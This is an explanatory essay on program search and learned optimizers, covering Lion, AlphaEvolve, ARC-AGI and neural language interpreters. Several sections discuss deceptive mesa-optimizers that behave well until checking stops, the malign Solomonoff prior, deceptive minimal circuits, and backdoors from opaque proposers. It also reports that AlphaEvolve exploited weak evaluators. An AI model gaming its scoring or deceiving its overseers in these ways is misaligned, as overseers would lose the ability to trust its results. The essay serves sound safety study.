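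The result was Lion, which keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight. Suppose the average for one weight is 0.2 and the new gradient is −1. Lion adds 90% of the average to 10% of the new gradient, which gives $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.08$. It uses only the sign of this number. Since 0.08 is positive, it lowers the weight by a fixed step, which would be the same size if the number were 0.0001 or 500. It then updates the running average to $0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.188$. A separate, standard term pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

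The program the search returned was harder to read. By the end of a typical run, about 70% of the statements had no effect on the output. After software removed these, the program still calculated the sign of a number by dividing the number by the square root of its square. It also calculated a hyperbolic cosine and overwrote the result without using it. Chen and colleagues simplified the remaining code by hand.

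Lion raised the accuracy of some image-recognition networks by up to 2%, and it cut training compute on one large image dataset by up to a factor of five. On some large language and image-text datasets, its results didn't differ significantly from AdamW's. Google has used it to train a model for search advertising.

The search scored programs on small tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, the score on small tasks kept rising after performance on larger ones had begun to fall. This gap between the score and what people wanted doesn't mean that the found program had an objective of its own. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training algorithms, recommends especially careful checks at different model sizes because of such gaps.

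A more recent system, *OPTScientist* (2026), uses several agents to search for training algorithms in a small typed language. According to the paper, unrestricted code search often produces programs that are invalid or hard to audit, while very narrow languages allow only variations on known algorithms. The system's language is a compromise that can express known techniques, such as momentum, and new combinations of them. As with Lion, the programs it finds are optimizers because people set it to search for optimizers.

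### Whether a search inside the program is worth the computation

These projects can't show how often a search will return an optimizer when the task isn't to find one. Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that gradient training will do so less often than people think. He uses "search" to mean comparing many candidates before choosing one. That takes computation and memory, which a network could use to carry out a better policy directly. A network's designers fix the amount of computation in advance, perhaps at 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Training then adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible within that limit. Vendrov thinks the resulting weights might well encode a loose collection of rules of thumb, though he adds that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient training favours.

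The argument is much less reassuring about program search, which some people turn to for safety. Vendrov thinks that evolution and human programmers do favour search, because both prefer short descriptions and explicit search is a short way to describe a complicated policy. He suggests that an agent trained entirely by gradient descent may be safer than a tool that writes C code on request, because the code is more likely to contain a search for some simple objective.

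Vendrov overstates how strongly short descriptions favour search, though. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but sorting 100 different numbers with it takes about $10^{158}$ shuffles on average. Levin's cost adds about 525 bits for those shuffles, so an ordinary sorting algorithm easily scores better. The program that OOPS found for the Towers of Hanoi is also short and general, but it produces the right moves without comparing alternatives, because the puzzle has a regular solution. Randomly generated mazes have much less regularity to exploit, and Vendrov allows that even gradient training might produce an inner search for them.

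John Wentworth answers that good searches don't try every possibility. People solve hard problems mostly by dividing them into smaller ones and using abstractions and analogies, and a learned optimizer could do the same. For example, a route with 20 turns and three choices at each has about 3.5 billion possibilities. If a program can identify the halfway point, it only has to search about 59,000 possibilities for each half, or 118,000 in all. If a similar shortcut added 200 bits of code to the path-finder but cut its time from 10,000 steps to 1,000, its total would be 1,500 bits, counting each step as one bit. That would be lower than the total for the table of moves, even for a single maze.

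Vendrov replied that a process that considers only a few dozen possibilities isn't very search-like. He contrasts DeepMind's AlphaZero, which examines tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move, with its AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II and probably chooses its actions without comparing many alternatives. Wentworth counts any general method for solving problems as search. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is". AutoML-Zero's gradient-descent program illustrates the difficulty because it calculates only the adjustment, never the squared error that it reduces. It is therefore debatable whether the program represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

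The dispute about the word has limited importance for safety. Vendrov accepts that gradient training could produce systems that pursue goals without comparing many candidates, as a thermostat does by comparing the current temperature with the desired one. His argument suggests that inner search is less likely in networks with a fixed budget, but it doesn't rule out other ways of pursuing the wrong goal.

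### When the objective differs from the score

Selecting programs by their outputs may not determine their objectives. Hubinger and colleagues show this with an example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Programs are scored by how often the lamp lights up. A program whose objective is to press the button will behave exactly like one whose objective is to light the lamp, so the score can't distinguish them. The problem is the same whether the search uses mutation, enumeration or gradient training.

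Source code could help here if it contains a clear line that compares options, because a reader could check what that line measures. It wouldn't help if the objective were spread over a large table of numbers.

A preference for short programs can make the wrong objective more likely. In the maze where every door is red, recognizing a door might take 40 bits of code and recognizing red only 10. A path-finder that heads for red is then 30 bits shorter than one that heads for doors, and Levin search gives it about a billion times as much computing time. Hubinger and colleagues expect that some wrong objectives will usually be simpler than the right one, because there are many more wrong objectives.

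Penalizing running time discourages optimizers, but it also favours optimizers that pursue an easily measured substitute for the score. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people mostly care directly about things like food, company and avoiding pain. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about having descendants. Before deciding not to stub a toe, this child would have to spend time working out that stubbing it slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later.

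Whether a different objective is dangerous depends on what the program can do. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and methods extend to the real world. The extreme case is a program that understands how people are selecting it and behaves well only until they stop checking. In 2019, they wrote that existing machine learning systems didn't produce dangerous learned optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

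In a discussion of *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Paul Christiano suggested using the same powerful search again to look for inputs that make the program it found behave badly. If the search finds one, people can choose not to run the program. This requires an automatic test for bad behaviour, and one reader doubted that anyone could write a reliable one.

### Agents inside the shortest programs

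Christiano has also argued that a strong enough preference for short programs could lead to all three problems at once. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which gives each program of $l$ bits a weight of $2^{-l}$, regardless of how long the program runs.

Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). He begins with a joke language that is the same as Python except that programmers have to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a single command that runs it. If the joke language had a safety feature that Python lacks, most of the shortest programs would bypass it.

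Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type. One program that fits the data simulates the person, and another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and reads off the typing. A third simulates a different, simpler universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants work out that somebody may be using the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision. They simulate our universe and copy the person's typing into the part of their own universe that the program reads. When the important decision comes, they change the prediction to suit themselves.

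The third program is judged only by its length, and its code doesn't have to describe the inhabitants. Xu estimates that a simple universe with intelligent life might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, can take as few as six bytes. The data available for an important decision might contain at least a million bytes of information. Xu thinks that any program that still fits the data will be at least that long, so specifying the universe would take up only a tiny part of the program.

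One objection is that a program that predicts well and then betrays its users must be longer than one that simply predicts well. Xu replies that the program's inhabitants work out the betrayal themselves, so it adds no length. Another objection is that simulating other universes would take too much computation to be worthwhile for the inhabitants. Xu replies that some universes may have far more computing power than others, and that one simple universe with suitable inhabitants could be enough.

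Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument but wrote in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that it isn't obviously flawed. A program that simulates our universe also has to specify where in that universe the data come from. People know that the predictor must be somewhere with a computer, but Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this, so it doesn't rule out data from the inside of a star. The inhabitants of another universe would care only about places where someone makes decisions, so a program that simulates them gets much of this information without extra code.

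Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because many conditions would have to hold. The other universe must be simple, evolve life fairly early and have enormous computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals trying the same thing. The argument remains in dispute, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten essays on it and related questions from 2018 to 2025.

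No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the argument's relevance to real searches depends on how they account for running time. Levin's measure adds only 332 bits for a running time of $10^{100}$ steps, so it wouldn't necessarily rank a program that simulates a universe below other programs. But no actual search will run a program for that long, so none will find the simulated universe.

A smaller version of the problem might remain even with a limit on running time. One reader of Wyeth's essay proposed considering only programs below some length and running time. The resulting predictor's total error would exceed that of any good program in this set by at most a fixed amount. Another reader answered that the search might still find a learned optimizer that predicts well while it waits for the right time to make errors. If that fixed amount is 1,000 bits, and giving the truth a probability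 of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of error, the optimizer can make about 100 such errors at times it chooses. The first reader doubted that a general-purpose predictor would be the shortest program for the job. The other thought it could easily be shorter than a description of a moderately complicated world, but neither offered a proof.

### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

If the trouble comes from ignoring time, a search that penalizes only computation might avoid it. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent with its own goals. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Each gate works only once per input, so the number of gates measures the total computation.

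Christiano suspected that the answer was no. Suppose a circuit contains an agent that asks itself whether it should predict well, decides that it should, and then does. A smaller circuit could skip the question and just predict, which would remove both the wasted computation and the agent's chance to decide differently. But Christiano couldn't prove this. The agent's reasoning might be so entangled with the useful calculation that no efficient method could separate them, even if a smaller circuit exists.

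In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a related conjecture, which they called speculative, that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a learned optimizer. But three months later, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that small circuits might not be safe. A circuit might have to handle many tasks, each with its own training data. Storing a solution for each task might take 1,000 gates per task, while a general learning algorithm might take 50,000 gates however many tasks there are. With more than 50 tasks, the learning algorithm would be smaller.

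The circuit then trains a new model for each task, but the smallest circuit doesn't necessarily train the smallest or safest models. For instance, if its learning algorithm prefers short programs, that algorithm could have all the problems of other searches that prefer short programs. Hubinger proves that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks behaves deceptively on one of them, there is a way to combine the tasks into a single task whose smallest circuit is also deceptive.

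The proof leaves open whether any such set of tasks exists. One reader asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain the right policy from the start. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. There are too many curves to store an answer for each, and he would be surprised if anything were much faster than a method like gradient descent. The reader agreed that storing the answers wouldn't work but still expected the best circuit to use direct shortcuts rather than a general learning algorithm.

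Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the fact that the circuit learns, or anything specific to deception. The proof would work equally well for any other property of a circuit's behaviour. The case against small circuits therefore rests on the assumption that the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks is sometimes one that learns. AutoML-Zero gives that assumption some support, since its search switched from stored weights to learning when the number of tasks rose from 1 to 100. But people had built a place for learning into every program, and the learning algorithm the search found was harmless.

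## Can program search do without trained networks?

Readable code only partly avoids opacity if people need an opaque network to find or run it. Levin search, the original FlashFill and the genetic programming of the 1990s use no trained network, but most of the recent successes use one.

### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search produces a program that is itself a network. The proposer suggests a wiring diagram, which lists the operations a network performs and shows which outputs feed into which operations. The computer fills the diagram with random weights, trains them by gradient descent, and scores the diagram by testing the trained network on new examples. The proposer then uses the scores so far to choose another diagram, and the loop repeats.

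The standard search spaces in neural architecture search are small. In NAS-Bench-101, a collection of networks that recognize objects in small pictures, every network repeats one module called a cell. *FreeREA* (2022), which presents a search method, reports that each cell has at most seven nodes and nine connections, with three operations to choose from. Two are convolutions, which calculate weighted sums over small patches of the picture, and the third keeps the largest value in each patch.

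These rules allow 423,624 different networks. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), researchers trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, which produced more than five million trained models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports that this took 120 years of computing on one of Google's AI chips. Anyone with a new search method can now look up a network's score instead of training it. A second collection, *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), has 15,625 cells, because each cell has six connections and each can be one of five operations.

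Picking one of 423,624 networks takes about 19 bits, roughly as many as picking a program in the small language for rearranging names. The space is far from Turing-complete because it is a finite list of networks that each finish after a fixed number of steps.

Anyone can read the winning diagram, but it is a tiny part of the trained network that people end up using. Suppose a convolution covers patches of 3×3 pixels, reads 128 numbers for each pixel and outputs 128. It has 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights, all set by gradient descent. At 32 bits per weight, this one operation holds 4.7 million bits, compared with 19 bits for the choice of diagram. Gradient training supplies nearly everything in the result, so neural architecture search can't avoid its opacity.

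The search also contributes less than its successes might suggest. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, chose diagrams at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. On two standard tests, one with text and one with pictures, this did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method. They also tried random search with weight sharing, in which one large network contains all the candidates as paths through it. This gave the best result of any architecture search on the text test and a highly competitive one on the picture test.

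One likely reason is that people had already left most of the bad designs out of the search space. Trying 300 random designs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the best 1%, and in a well-chosen space a design that good may be almost as good as the best.

Later methods reduced the computation the loop needs. FreeREA, for example, scores designs without training them, though the selected design still needs training. AI systems that automate AI research can now rewrite the whole training program instead of choosing from a list of parts, but if the goal is a better network, the result is again a large set of trained weights.

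### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A search can also use a trained network to propose programs but return a program that contains no network. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in December 2023, was an early success of this kind. One problem it was applied to comes from the card game SET, which has 81 cards, each with four features, such as colour and shape. Each feature has three options. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a cap set. The largest cap set in the game has 20 cards, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be when the cards have more features.

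People wrote most of the program, which goes through the cards in order of priority and takes each one unless it would complete a set. FunSearch looks for the function that assigns the priorities. If every card has the same priority, the program takes them in the order listed and collects all the cards that use only the first two options for each feature. With eight features, that is $2^8 = 256$ cards.

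In each cycle, a language model reads a few of the better priority functions found so far and writes a new one. The computer runs the program with the new function, counts the cards in the resulting cap set and stores the function with its score. FunSearch eventually found a function that gives 512 cards for eight features, up from the previous record of 496. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes this as one of the first results on open problems to come from a language model. FunSearch also found better rules for packing items into as few bins as possible.

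AlphaEvolve, its successor, runs the same kind of loop. People give it a problem description, a simple first program and an evaluator that scores programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into its database. To maintain variety, it may keep separate populations or keep good programs of different lengths.

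*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares FunSearch with AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines and needs millions of suggestions from a language model, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. Larger language models help AlphaEvolve but didn't help FunSearch.

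Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. One improvement concerns Kakeya sets. Take a cube of $p \times p \times p$ points, where $p$ is a prime number and each coordinate wraps round to 0 after $p-1$. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with

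$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. When $p$ is 5, the set has 53 of the cube's 125 points. This slightly sharpened the best earlier bound. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works and derived the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean.

### What the mathematicians could read

The Kakeya construction can be written in one line of algebra and has been proved to work for infinitely many primes. It is general because the mathematicians scored each program on many large values of $p$, a setup they call "generalizer mode".

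For most problems, where the goal was only to find a good construction, AlphaEvolve ran in "search mode", which looks for programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. This saves money because one slow call to a language model produces a program that can test millions of candidates cheaply. The final object often comes from a chain of programs, with broad searches early and fine adjustments later.

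Georgiev and colleagues write that the programs produced in search mode aren't easy to interpret, although people can still study the objects the programs find. One such object inspired a further paper by Tao. These programs are also optimizers, but people deliberately searched for them, as they did for AutoML-Zero's learning algorithms.

Generalizer mode didn't always give clear results either. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof for a Kakeya construction involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. AlphaEvolve's code was a useful starting point, but the mathematicians simplified the construction, came to understand it and found a better one themselves.

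When the mathematicians wanted programs that people could interpret and that worked for many problem sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve less data, often only its best solutions for small sizes. They think this encouraged more fundamental ideas. This fits the sceptics' claim that something besides the score has to select for understanding, though here a simple change to the setup was enough to help.

AlphaEvolve also exploited weaknesses in the scoring, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function that is never negative, but an evaluator can only check a limited number of points. If it checks 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at each of those points, although it is negative everywhere between them. In other cases, the weakness was that the evaluator relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

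People supplied more of the structure than the three inputs suggest. Users who were experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. In one experiment on two-dimensional Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve found only fairly weak constructions until the mathematicians told it what size was possible. Its constructions then improved immediately and eventually matched that size. Setting up a problem took no more than a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

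### Opaque proposers and opaque products

The Kakeya construction contains no network, and anyone can check it without knowing how a language model works. This illustrates Skalse's point that people can trust a program without trusting the system that found it. A convolutional network found by architecture search differs because the network people use is itself opaque.

A language model that proposes changes to programs remains opaque even when its weights are public. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that works with such models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. People can inspect the search code and the model's weights, but they still can't say why the model suggested one change rather than another. The description of *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models*, a tutorial at the programming-languages conference POPL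 in 2026, calls language models a "powerful, albeit opaque, engine" for generating code.

An opaque proposer still affects which program the search produces, because many programs may score equally well and the proposer decides which of them the search tries. An untrustworthy proposer could therefore insert the kind of backdoor Skalse worried about, unless a proof ruled it out.

The proposer's quality also matters. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap language model could beat the best published bound for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Expensive models alone sometimes did worse than a mix of expensive and cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap ones added variety.

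Keeping the network out of the product works best when one program is used for a long time. A program that schedules work in a data centre can run for years after the search that found it has ended. But if every task needs a new program, as in ARC-AGI, people have to deploy the whole search, including its language model. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

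### Results on ARC-AGI

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Most people can solve most puzzles, typically in a couple of minutes. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, which makes it a demanding test for search without a network.

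The best recent evidence on program search without neural networks comes from AlexNot. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes how it evolves programs, preferring those that give the most compact account of the example grids. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search towards ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Claude helped write its code, but AlexNot uses no language model when solving puzzles.

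| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Evolutionary program search, no network | 13.33% | Public evaluation puzzles |
| NVARC, the 2025 winner | Neural network | 24.03% | Private puzzles |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Program search and neural network | 31.53% | Competition leaderboard |
| Small network trained from scratch | 76 million weights | 35.69% | Public leaderboard |
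| Frieder's agents | Language model writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Public leaderboard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General-purpose language model | 95.8% | ARC Prize's results table |

The tests differ, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the gap between 13% and 87% is far too large for those differences to explain. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the 2026 competition that still searches over programs. Several agents separately write and run programs that transform the grids, then compare the results with the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The agents all run on a language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on four graphics chips. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the competition's overall winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles,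 and four teams passed 85%.

AlexNot costs little to run, but a larger computing budget alone seems unlikely to bring it level with the 2025 winner. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winner's cost as $0.20 per puzzle, about 5,700 times AlexNot's. In a search that tries programs in order of length, a budget 5,700 times larger reaches programs about 12 bits longer, which is three more operations in a language with 16 operations. AlexNot might gain more than this because it evolves its programs and gets partial credit.

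Combining the systems helped, which suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that the network misses. Case and Danger argue that the field should keep neural networks but build systems with a larger symbolic part. A version of AlexNot also rediscovered known equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. Like FlashFill, AlexNot does well where people can choose a language that suits the task.

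### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and what counts as winning, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which has a language model write each game's rules as a program. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, revises it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan the next moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Part of the gain came from replaying games with scores below 80 at a higher setting and keeping the better result. Even so, writing and testing programs greatly improved the model's performance without changing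 its weights.

A person can read the program to see which rules the system is using. But the language model has to write a new program for every game, and it also has to group the coloured squares into objects before there are any rules to test. In a mid-2026 contest for smaller open models, the winning team, Tufa Labs, also had its model write Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team's hand-built tools made the model worse, and that the gains came from better models and from giving them the game as images. In the second- and third-placed systems, the language model chose each move from the board instead of writing a program to play the game.

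Newer models write something like a program without any such setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. One note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded the level and the direction part of a mechanism was pointing.

When ARC Prize let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7%. It scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, in a form people can't read. The second setup also condensed long conversations, so the hidden reasoning may not account for the whole difference. But the result suggests that the readable notes leave out much of what the model uses. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning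 preserved and 70.3% without it by November.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols, reacted to the first Astra results in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He felt vindicated because the model builds symbolic models of the games, but disappointed that outsiders know so little about how it builds them.

### Ndea and guided synthesis

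Chollet has argued since 2019 that deep learning alone generalizes poorly to new problems, and that an AI should write a small program for each one. Turing Post (2025) presents his company, Ndea, as the next step in that argument. Ndea says its first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis, and its larger aim is AI that can invent and discover things independently. In this kind of guided synthesis, a trained network suggests where to look and a search tests the suggestions, as DreamCoder did on a small scale. The proposal is a way to make program search fast enough to be useful, and it still relies on a trained network.

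Other groups have shown that guidance helps. SOAR, which won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, retrains a language model on records of its own searches to make it better at proposing programs. ARC Prize reports that SOAR solved up to 52% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI without a programming language designed for them.

Ndea has shown little publicly as of late 2026. ARC Prize's list of model results from June to November includes nothing from the company, though this may not mean much, since Chollet created the benchmark. The clearest published work linked to Ndea is the Neural Language Interpreter, which Macfarlane, Bonnet and two colleagues describe in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*. Bonnet works at Ndea, and the paper thanks Chollet for early conversations. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper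 (van Hoof, 2026, *Paper Matthew accepted at ICLR*).

### A language that is itself learned

With the Neural Language Interpreter, people don't need to design a language. One network reads examples of a task and writes a program as a list of numbered symbols. A second network, the executor, carries out the symbols one at a time. The symbols mean nothing at first, and training adjusts both networks until their programs give the right output for an example that the first network hasn't seen. A penalty on the number of different symbols encourages reuse.

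In one experiment, the training tasks were to shift a list to the left by one to five places. After training, symbol 231 shifted a list by one place and symbol 476 by two, so the program for a shift of five was "231 476 476". The test tasks were shifts of six to ten places, which were not in the training data. The first network's own guesses were all wrong, but accuracy rose to 99% when gradient ascent improved them. For a shift of eight, gradient ascent found a program with four copies of 231 and two of 476.

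The best competing method without a symbolic program got 3%. Without discrete symbols, the Neural Language Interpreter also failed almost completely on new kinds of task, so the symbols help it generalize. On DeepCoder, a harder benchmark of short programs that process lists, the interpreter learned only from inputs and outputs but was competitive with a system that had learned from correct programs.

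Anyone can count the symbols in such a program, but their meaning is in the executor's weights. With no definition to consult, the researchers could identify symbol 231 only because shifting a list is a familiar operation and the training tasks contained little else. Nothing guarantees that the symbol does the same thing to every list. The printed program also differs slightly from the one that runs. After the search, the executor still works with blends of symbols, because rounding them to single symbols could change the result. A blend may be mostly 231 with a little of another symbol.

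The programs DreamCoder has already found would still run without its neural network, because its library consists of code, whereas a program such as "231 476 476" does nothing without its executor. The language of that program is also still very simple. Each symbol does one fixed job, because the language has no "if" and no operation that takes a number, such as "shift by $k$". Macfarlane and colleagues list these omissions as limitations. Adding the missing features would make the language more useful, but a symbol's effect could then depend on the symbols and data around it, which would make its meaning harder to find by experiment.
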